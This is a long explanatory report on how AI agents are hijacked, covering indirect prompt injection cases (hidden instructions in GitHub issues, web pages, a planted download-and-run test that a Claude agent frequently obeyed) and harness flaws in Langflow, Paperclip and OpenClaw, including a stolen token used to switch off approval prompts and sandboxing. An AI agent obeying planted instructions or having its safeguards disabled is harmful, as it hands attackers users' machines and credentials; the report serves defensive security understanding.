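# How attackers hijack AI agents through software vulnerabilities and use them to run commands

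## What an AI agent is made of and how one is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent on the user's computer can rename a thousand files instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot would. People now use agents to write software, sort email and do routine office work, and for these jobs an agent needs access to files, accounts and often a command line. Whoever takes control of the agent gets that access. Hijacking an agent means making it, or the software that runs it, act for an attacker instead of its user. The worst outcome is usually remote code execution, which means the attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

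### From a request to a command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces the software to readers.

The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. The harness puts the request in a much longer prompt that also contains general instructions, a description of every tool the model can use, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. It sends all of this to the model as text. One of the tools is a shell, the program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system.

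In Bolin's example, the model returns a text request to display the README with the shell tool. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet, because a model "actually only proposes a tool call", as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam write in *From model to agent* (2026), which describes the version that OpenAI runs on its own servers. The harness runs the command, adds the README's contents to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then output a tool call to make an edit, followed by another to view the result. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before the model outputs a final message to the user instead of another tool call.

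Only the harness can execute anything, so it enforces the permission rules. It may show an approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent before a risky action. It may also run the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can use. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools a user adds from other sources must provide their own protection.

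An agent's memory is, at its simplest, the conversation so far, which the harness resends with every new message and condenses when it grows too long. Some agents also save notes or snapshots of their work to a disk or database and load them later. Many also hold secrets, such as the token an agent needs to publish code. A token is a secret string that proves to a service that its holder may act for an account. In OpenAI's hosted system, according to Xu and colleagues, the model and its container receive only placeholders, and a separate proxy inserts the real secret when traffic leaves for an approved destination. An agent on a developer's laptop often has no such proxy and can read any credentials the developer's account can read.

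Users give Codex CLI instructions in a terminal window. Other agents have a control interface, which is a web page or network service for configuring and instructing the agent. An agent's reach is all the systems, data and accounts it can access with its permissions and stored secrets.

### Two ways in

One way to hijack an agent is to exploit a bug in its harness, which is ordinary software. The attacker then doesn't need to manipulate the model, which may not even be running. The other way is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model to follow in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or an error report. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, gives the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

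Both routes work against commercial products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised break-ins that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. One target was a platform on which customers build their own agents and write tools for them in Python. A debugging page ran that Python directly, with any input the customer chose, so any caution the model had learned in training offered no protection. The feature was meant to run customers' code. The problem was that the container where the code ran allowed unrestricted outbound connections, held certificates and details of internal services, and kept data from one session to the next.

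The other target was an assistant that reads bug reports, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls issues, and proposes fixes. Anyone who could view a project could file an issue, but the assistant started work only when the project's owner tagged the issue. The testers hid instructions in an issue using formatting that showed blank space on the page but kept the text in the raw version. The owner saw a harmless report and tagged it, and the assistant then read the raw version. Its shell tool accepted only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands can start other programs, and the hidden instructions used one of them. The testers gained remote code execution on the hosting server and could reach stored copies of other projects from there.

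That second break-in needed both kinds of weakness. With planted text alone, an attacker could make the assistant misuse its tools, but only within the tools' limits. An outsider couldn't exploit the flawed command filter directly, because only the assistant could call the shell. Many attacks combine the two for this reason. The model passes the attacker's text to an internal component that outsiders can't reach, and a flaw in that component removes the tool's limits.

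The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same effect in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI discovered two software flaws and at first judged them useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. Combined with an agent hijacking attack, however, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

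Academic research has concentrated on the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, and 4.7% with the layer where the agent acts (tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape). The reviewers consider this out of line with real-world risk. Part of the gap may exist because harness bugs tend to be published in security advisories or company blogs instead of academic papers.

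### Six kinds of flaw

Most of the weaknesses in agents are old ones in new places, Eykholt and colleagues observe. Six classes matter most here.

Missing authentication means a service carries out requests without checking who sent them. An office printer has this flaw if anyone on the network can open its settings page and change the paper size. On an agent's control interface, the requests can include running code, as with Langflow, a program for building agents.

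Failing to check a connection's origin is a subtler form of the same mistake. A web page can open certain connections to programs on the computer where the browser is running, and the browser labels each connection with its origin, the address of the site that asked for it. If a music player ignored this label, a recipe site could skip songs. The AI agent OpenClaw originally lacked this check, and its developers had to add it.

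Command injection lets text meant as data run as part of a system command. Suppose a program creates a folder by inserting a name typed by the user into a shell command. The shell treats certain punctuation marks as separators between commands, so a name that includes one of these marks followed by the command for printing today's date could make the computer print the date as well.

SQL injection is the equivalent for databases, which take queries in a language called SQL. If a library catalogue pastes a surname straight into a query, a search for O'Brien may cause an error because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker could put SQL after the apostrophe instead, and the database might run it.

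Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding program objects from stored data in a way that lets the data determine what code runs. For example, a saved chess game only needs to record where the pieces are. If the format also lets the file specify a function for the program to call on loading, someone who edits the file could make the program do anything it has permission to do. Agents that save and reload their memory are exposed to this.

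The last class is write access to the agent's own settings. If the harness keeps its permission rules in a folder where the agent works, one ordinary edit can turn off the approval prompt for all later actions. This can happen without a programming error in the usual sense, because the file tool and the settings file each work as designed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same folder. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the compiler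 used its own permission, not the customer's, and overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy said the fault arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing records.

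An agent is in a similar position to the compiler because it holds its user's permissions while reading text from people who have none of them. But the compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging notes, so a programmer could attach the proper permission to each. A language model has no such separate parts to which a programmer could attach different permissions.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can permanently fix the O'Brien problem with a parameterised query, which keeps the name separate from the command so that the database can never interpret the name as an instruction. A language model, however, receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in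 a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's criteria and the candidate's line are both just text that affects the prediction.

In Codex, every item in a prompt has a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Developers can also mark outside content as data, or train a model to favour instructions from the right source. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not inherently make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

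*NIST's Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US standards agency, presents agent hijacking as the latest form of an age-old problem. (NIST uses "hijacking" only for attacks through planted text.) This is compatible with David C's warning, because both accounts attribute the problem to trusted instructions and untrusted data arriving together. The warning is about the fix. An engineer who thinks of SQL injection will look for the model's version of the parameterised query, and nobody has found one.

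### Early history

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Researchers at first assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. It showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the assistant read the page from the browser's sidebar. The paper also described attacks through emails that an assistant processes automatically, code that a programming assistant draws on, and a short planted text that makes the model fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues expected the worst intrusions from future systems that would act with little oversight, and they described injections that could copy themselves into an agent's memory or spread by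 email like a worm.

By January 2025, CAISI, a US government center within NIST, was measuring how easily agents could be hijacked. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters planted instructions while working on a legitimate task. CAISI added a test for remote code execution. It gave the agent a command line on a machine that stood in for the user's computer, and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent, running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, frequently complied.

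OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). According to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list's first entry is goal hijack, in which malicious content changes an agent's goal, and its fifth is unexpected code execution. OWASP's older list, for language-model applications in general, still ranked prompt injection first in August 2026, as Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). As that title suggests, a high rank doesn't mean that attacks are common.

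### How the security world records a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a shared name for a publicly known vulnerability. It consists of a year and a serial number. Software makers and other organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign CVE numbers.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 and above considered critical. The base score depends on whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it harms the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. It leaves out how likely an attack is and what a particular owner has connected to the flawed program. The second omission is serious for agents because a flaw that is a nuisance on an empty test machine may be disastrous on one that holds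 a company's publishing tokens.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are actively exploiting it, according to agency alerts reposted by Cal Poly. The catalog therefore excludes flaws that only researchers have demonstrated, however high their scores.

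A flaw's listing in the catalog affects how fast US federal civilian agencies must deal with it. CISA (2026) issued new rules on 10 June. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadline now depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports that agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four criteria, and two weeks or two months for lower risks.

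ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an August 2026 case in which all three records appear together. CVE-2026-60004, a code injection flaw in the code-hosting program Gitea, had a CVSS score of 9.8. CISA listed it on 25 August with a deadline of 28 August. Two of the six flaws that CISA added the next day were eleven years old.

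## Langflow: attackers run code on agent servers that ask for no login

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by drawing them. A user places boxes on a canvas (a language model, a document search, a database) and joins them with lines to make a diagram called a flow. Each box contains Python code that the user can edit, and the Langflow server runs this code when it builds the flow. Flows usually need keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases, so a Langflow server holds many secrets.

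Langflow lets owners mark a flow as public so that outsiders can use it without an account, for example as a support chatbot on a company's website. Programs send requests for public flows to an address on the server, called an endpoint, which by design requires no login. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was that this endpoint also accepted other input.

### A request that brought its own code

Langflow's developers meant to let strangers use public flows, but a request to build one could also include an optional field with a complete flow definition. If a visitor filled in this field, the server built the visitor's flow instead of the one the owner had stored. The server ran the Python in that definition while it was still assembling the flow, so the code ran even if the flow itself wouldn't have worked. The code ran with no sandbox and had every permission Langflow itself had. GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX*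 (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of the official advisory, traces the code through ten steps inside the program, none of which involves a language model.

An attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which appears in any shared link. On a server with default settings, an attacker could instead create a public flow and attack through it, because Langflow's automatic login gave administrator rights to anyone who could reach the server. This login was intended for developers working on their own machines.

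Langflow had a similar flaw earlier, CVE-2025-3248, which let anyone run Python through the endpoint that checks users' code for errors. Version 1.3.0 fixed it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). That fix put the endpoint behind a login. Aviral Srivastava, who reported the new flaw on 26 February 2026, told the security news site The Hacker News that the same fix wouldn't work because requiring a login would break public flows. The fix for the new flaw instead removed the optional field, so that the public endpoint could build only what the owner had stored.

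### The first 48 hours

Langflow's maintainers published the advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys across several cloud providers and regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 UTC the next day, 20 hours after the advisory.

The attacks began with scans from four internet addresses, which all sent the same test within 35 minutes. The injected code only looked up the user account Langflow was running under and sent its name to an outside server, which is enough to show an attacker that the target is vulnerable. The requests carried the name of nuclei, a scanning program that checks servers against a template for each known flaw. The official nuclei collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately. Sysdig thinks a single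 operator was behind all four addresses.

Attackers using their own scripts followed about an hour later. One of them listed folders, read the system's file of user accounts and tried to download a second program from a server prepared in advance.

In the third phase, from about the 24th hour to the 30th, an attacker copied the environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. On a Langflow server, these often include database passwords and API keys. The attacker then searched for database and configuration files and read the ones that held application secrets. This attacker and the one with the prepared server sent the stolen data to the same machine, so they may have been one person. The six addresses that Sysdig recorded over 48 hours could therefore belong to only two operators.

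Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub when the attacks began, and concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory's description. They may have had to write little code themselves, because the advisory, as GCVE reproduces it, includes a complete working example. However, the record was last edited on 26 March, so the example may have been added later.

### What a decoy can show

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy server, so almost all traffic to it is hostile, and the owner can log every command. Sysdig's record is good evidence of what attackers wanted and how they worked, but much weaker evidence about victims. Although Sysdig writes that the stolen credentials gave access to connected databases, it documents thefts only on its own machines. The number of companies that lost keys that week is unknown.

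The first attack may have come less than 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory, so it couldn't have seen an earlier attack on somebody else's server.

Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks in progress, presents the case as part of a trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* gives figures from the security company Rapid7 on the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA. Over a year, the median fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Both sets of figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't describe the average flaw.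 The time to exploitation also varies widely among exploited flaws. Another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, went nearly eight months between publication and the first known attack.

### A deadline before the fix

CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to its catalog on 25 March, eight days after the advisory, and gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fixes. At that point, no official release contained a fix.

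Langflow 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, although its release notes mentioned a fix and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed it as safe. The maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but that hadn't been released yet. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, attacked 1.8.2 with a public exploit, which worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image. The maintainers then confirmed that 1.9.0 was the fixed version, and the corrected advisory lists all versions up to and including 1.8.2 as vulnerable.

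CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the release of 1.9.0 to 14 April, six days after CISA's deadline. Version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, but until 1.9.0 came out users could switch to a development build, which Engelberg and Ouzan had tested successfully, or block access to the endpoint.

Reports give the flaw different CVSS severity scores because they use different versions of the scoring system. The score is 9.8 under version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0, and both scores are rated critical. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) lists both.

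### Two intruders, followed for weeks

The security company VulnCheck also ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys, and left them online long enough to see what intruders did after the first hour. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes two of them.

One attack used CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in file uploads. Langflow accepted file names that pointed outside the upload folder, so an attacker could write a file elsewhere on the server and use it to run code. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 and estimates that about 7,000 Langflow servers were publicly reachable when it became known. Version 1.10.0 fixed it. VulnCheck's decoy went online on 12 May with automatic login switched on, and an intruder had broken in by 20 May. Over the next two weeks or so, they installed remote-control software, set up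 an hourly task, and ran a program that collected credentials for 20 seconds.

The other intruder got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, the flaw from the year before. This intruder mined cryptocurrency, switched off the machine's audit log and later used the decoy to scan for more targets.

VulnCheck reports no attempt by either intruder to use an agent on the server. Both wanted the credentials and the computing power. But on a decoy running Flowise, another platform for building AI applications, Sekoia recorded an attacker who stole credentials and also tried to misuse the AI agent.

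### The June campaign

*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 25 June an attacker returned to an internet-facing Langflow server they had first attacked three days earlier. This time the attacker also used CVE-2026-55255, a flaw that let any logged-in user run another user's flow by giving its identifier, because Langflow didn't check who owned the flow. The identifiers are too long to guess, but the attacker got some from an endpoint that listed them. The attacker then sent those flows a short instruction to leak API keys, hoping that a flow running with its owner's credentials would reveal them.

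The operator gave up after two such requests and put most of the effort into repeated attempts on CVE-2026-33017. Each attempt was meant to download a second program, which never arrived. Clark notes that the flaw the operator gave up on had the higher severity score, 9.9 against 9.3. It scores so high because it lets an attacker cross from one customer's data to another's, which is dangerous on a hosted service with many customers. On a server with one owner, an attacker who can already run code gains nothing from it.

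Clark saw no sign that a language model was directing this operation, which repeated a fixed script and retried a dead download about five times. Less than two weeks later, Riley (2026) reported in *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* on a case where an AI agent was the attacker.

### Counting flaws and victims

By August, VulnCheck's list of exploited Langflow flaws had twelve entries, eleven of them added in 2026. CISA's catalog had six. The table gives dates from Reiter and colleagues for six of VulnCheck's twelve.

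| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the code checker | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through the public-flow endpoint | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Write files outside the upload folder | 8 June 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's flow | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
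| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code without a login | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs login tokens | 11 August 2026 | No |

CSA Singapore also issued a government alert about CVE-2026-9198 on 6 August, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026). CrowdSec counted 275 internet addresses sending requests that matched CVE-2026-33497 between 19 and 31 August.

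Reiter and colleagues also report more than 15,000 "successful attempts" through three flaws: CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769. The attempts succeeded against VulnCheck's own decoys, so they don't show that anyone else's server was compromised. The figure counts attempts, not attackers or servers, and one script can hit the same decoy many times. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported this as 15,000 attacks that successfully exploited Langflow instances, without mentioning the decoys.

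The 7,000 figure has also changed meaning between sources. Callahan (2026) writes in *Langflow's 12th Exploited CVE Confirms AI Frameworks Are Now Credential Harvesting Infrastructure* that the June campaign targeted about 7,000 servers, but Clark's data for that campaign cover one operator and one server. Clark does mention about 7,000 servers "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017 in general, but gives no source. The number matches Daily Security Review's estimate of how many Langflow servers were reachable, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

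### Late summer and autumn

CVE-2026-0768, the thirteenth flaw by VulnCheck's count, lets an attacker run Python as root, the account with full control of the machine. It is in the code checker of Langflow's component editor, apparently the same part of the program as the 2025 flaw. A researcher reported it in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to software makers. The programme made it public in January 2026 without a fix, and GCVE (2026) dates the first known exploitation to 29 August, about seven months later.

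VulnCheck's decoys registered more than 50 attempts on the first morning, although no public exploit was known, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. SecurityWeek later put the total above 360. The attackers, mostly using Russian addresses, looked for OpenAI and Amazon cloud keys, Langflow's own secret key and SSH access, a way to log in to other machines. The only decoys they hit were in the UK, which may reflect an interest in British targets or just where VulnCheck had placed its decoys.

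The published record lists version 1.4.2 as affected, but Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) advised users to run 1.12.0 or later and to treat the upgrade as "necessary but unverified", because the vendor hadn't confirmed that any version fixed the vulnerability.

Attacks also got easier to carry out. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that an October release of Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing and exploiting flaws, added six modules for Langflow, five of them for critical remote code execution flaws. On 28 October IBM, which now owns Langflow, disclosed two more flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, both scored 9.8. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports no known attacks on them as of 3 November.

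Version 1.13.0 fixes both and turns automatic login off by default. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) notes that Langflow's code already contained a warning that the setting "should only be used in development environments". Automatic login nevertheless stayed on by default until 22 October, seven months after the March advisory explained how it helped attackers. The operator in June began by checking for it. Changing the default probably does more than any single patch because it also protects new users who never read the security advice, though it doesn't protect an endpoint that is meant to work without a login.

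### Paperclip: an account for anyone who asks

Paperclip is an open-source control interface for running teams of agents. Its developers promote it for companies with no human staff. A user can import a whole "company" from a file that defines its agents and the commands they run, so the file is in effect a program. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at Oasis Security found in Paperclip.

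The worst, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Unlike Langflow's public endpoint, Paperclip had a login, but anyone could sign up without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful API key. Only an administrator could create a company directly, but importing one, which has the same result, required only the key. An outsider could therefore import a company containing an agent set to run a command of their choice, then start the agent. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41679* adds that the attack takes six requests and works against the default configuration of Paperclip's authenticated mode.

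The second flaw, scored 8.3, is missing authentication on several endpoints, which returned internal data to anyone who requested it. Layani lists it among three routes to running code, but by Layani's description it only exposed information that could help an attacker.

The third, scored 9.6, affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers. In this mode Paperclip accepted connections only from the same machine and treated every one as coming from an administrator. If the developer opened a malicious page, the attacker could use DNS rebinding, which means changing the address behind a website's name after the page has loaded. The browser, running on the same machine, then sent the page's requests to Paperclip while still treating them as requests to the original site. This let the page import an agent and start it.

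Paperclip's developers fixed the sign-up flaw by allowing only administrators to import new companies. They fixed the browser flaw by adding a check on the hostname in each request. Layani and Field Effect both give 2026.416.0 as the fixed version for all three flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, gives 0.3.1 for the browser flaw but agrees on the other two.

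Oasis demonstrated these attacks itself and reported no real ones. Paperclip's users also had more time to update than Langflow's. Paperclip released the fixed version, 2026.416.0, on 16 April, nearly four months before Oasis published its findings, whereas Langflow published its advisory in March, four weeks before it released a fix.

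## OpenClaw: a web page takes over an agent on the user's own computer

In January 2026, researchers found that an attacker could take over OpenClaw if the user opened a malicious web page. The attack worked even when OpenClaw ran on the user's own computer and accepted connections only from that computer, as it normally does. This setup prevents the direct attacks over the internet that were possible against Langflow's servers.

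OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people message through their usual chat apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw by the end of that week. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* lists email, calendars, smart-home services and food delivery among the things it connects to. Many users also give it access to their files and command line, and some let it run as root, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*.

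### The gateway and its control page

OpenClaw's main part is the gateway, a program on the user's computer that checks logins, stores settings and runs the agent. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that phones and other computers can connect to the gateway as "nodes", and that the gateway can then run commands on them, use their cameras or read their contacts. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

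The user can manage all this from a web page that the gateway provides. According to OpenClaw's documentation, *Control UI (browser)*, the user can chat with the agent there, install add-ons and edit settings, including the rules on which commands need approval. The page communicates with the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send messages. The page logs in by sending the gateway's token, which it kept in the browser's storage at the time of the flaw.

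### How a link leaked the token

The control page can also manage a gateway on another machine, which is useful to developers testing a new version of the page. To allow this, a link to the page can include a gateway address.

Before the fix, the control page saved any address it found in the link, connected to it immediately and sent the stored token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) points out that each of these steps is safe in isolation. Together they made the page a confused deputy, which used the owner's token on behalf of whoever had written the link. An attacker needed only a server to receive the token and a link containing that server's address.

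The attack worked only if the victim had already logged in to the control page, because otherwise the browser had no token to send. The official advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), gives this earlier login as the condition for being affected.

### The browser as a bridge

If the victim's gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could now log in to it. But most users ran OpenClaw locally, and the attacker couldn't connect to those gateways even with a valid token.

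A second flaw let the attacker get around this problem. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from interacting freely with another site or a program on the user's computer. This rule doesn't cover WebSockets, so the receiving program has to check each connection's origin itself. OpenClaw's gateway didn't do this, so a script on the attacker's page could open a connection from the victim's browser to the gateway on the same computer and log in with the stolen token.

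The attacker's commands then reached the gateway through the victim's browser. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't have stopped them, because the connection began and ended on the victim's machine. According to depthfirst, the attack took milliseconds once the page was open, and the victim didn't have to type or approve anything.

Most browsers offered no protection either. Oasis Security (2026) found that in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox let a web page open such a connection without a prompt. Safari blocked the connection when the page was loaded over an encrypted connection, as most pages are.

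Two teams found the flaw independently, both using AI. At depthfirst, a code-scanning system flagged the token leak, and the researcher Mav Levin combined it with the missing origin check. On 26 January, the security company Ethiack had its own AI agent test a running copy of OpenClaw. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) reports that the agent confirmed an attack in about an hour and 40 minutes.

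### Safeguards that the token could switch off

OpenClaw had two protections that one might expect to limit the damage. By default, it showed an approval prompt before running a dangerous command, and users could set it to run shell commands in a sandbox.

Neither the approval prompts nor the sandbox stopped the attack, because both were settings on the gateway and the stolen token carried permission to change them. Levin therefore didn't need to find a flaw in the sandbox. The demonstration sent one request to turn off the approval prompts, a second to make commands run directly on the computer instead of in the sandbox, and a third to run a command.

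Levin told The Hacker News (2026) that these defences "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", for example after a prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too. An approval prompt protects the user from the model, but the gateway identified the user by the token, so it treated an attacker who had the token as the user. Levin's version did not involve the model, because the final request went straight to the function that runs commands. Ethiack's version used the model by logging in and sending the agent a message that asked it to run the commands. That message arrived in the same way as any message from the owner.

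A credential shouldn't be able to change the safeguards meant to limit it. A bank's daily transfer limit offers little protection against a stolen password if the thief can use the same password to raise the limit. OpenClaw could have required something the browser didn't store, such as a confirmation typed at the computer itself, before anyone could weaken a protection. That would have made the control page less convenient, since one of its purposes is changing settings.

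MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, included the case in a February investigation of OpenClaw. MITRE lists changing an agent's configuration as a separate attack technique. It suggests a countermeasure for most techniques in the investigation, but for this one it writes only "Still Under Investigation".

OpenClaw's later documentation describes a partial fix. A browser with read-only access must get a new approval before it can make changes, but one that already has administrator access can still edit the approval rules and the rest of the configuration.

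### The fix and the tokens already stolen

Ethiack reported the flaw on 26 January, and OpenClaw's developers had fixed the code by the evening of the 28th. They released the fix on 30 January in version 2026.1.29. Since then, users have had to confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it. depthfirst gives 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable version and the advisory gives 2026.1.28, but 2026.1.29 is safe according to both.

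The official record, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. It would have scored 9.8 if the victim hadn't needed to open a link or page. CISA's assessment of 3 February, in the same record, notes that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack gave total control. The next day, University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

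Updating stopped the page from leaking the token, but a token that had already leaked still worked. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), an advisory on a later OpenClaw flaw, describes the gateway's token and password as reusable administrator credentials. depthfirst told users to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak. The University of Toronto advised users to replace tokens and other credentials if they had visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version. An intruder with control of the gateway could have copied the keys to every connected service. The university also recommended watching the logs for unauthorised configuration changes. If an intruder had turned off the approval prompts, installing the update wouldn't necessarily have turned them back on.

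The new confirmation step depended on users recognising a suspicious address. According to the later documentation, the page no longer uses stored credentials when a link specifies a gateway, so the user has to supply them again. This is a stronger fix because clicking "confirm" by mistake no longer gives away a stored token.

Web pages could still connect to the gateway after the leak was fixed. On 26 February, Oasis Security published a second attack that used the same bridge and needed no stolen token. Users could protect the gateway with a password instead of a token, and a script on any web page could try to guess the password. OpenClaw limited the number of guesses but exempted connections from the computer it ran on, so the researchers could make hundreds of guesses a second. That is fast enough to try a list of common passwords in less than a second. When a new device connected locally,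 the gateway also registered it without asking the user.

NIST's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* says this second flaw let attackers bypass both the origin checks and the limit on password guesses. It threatened users who had chosen their own password, but a long random token would have been impractical to guess. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. Its later documentation says OpenClaw still automatically approves browser connections from the same computer.

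### What the exposure counts measured

In reports from early 2026, the number of "exposed" OpenClaw installations ranges from 21,000 to 135,000. These numbers come from scans that count installations responding to connections from the public internet. Such an installation may still require a token. The scans can't detect a gateway that accepts only local connections, but CVE-2026-25253 affected those too. The counts therefore don't show how many people were vulnerable to the web-page attack.

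Censys found 21,639 installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 in less than a week. Most of them required a token. Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" but not for the project's newest name, so it may have missed recently updated copies.

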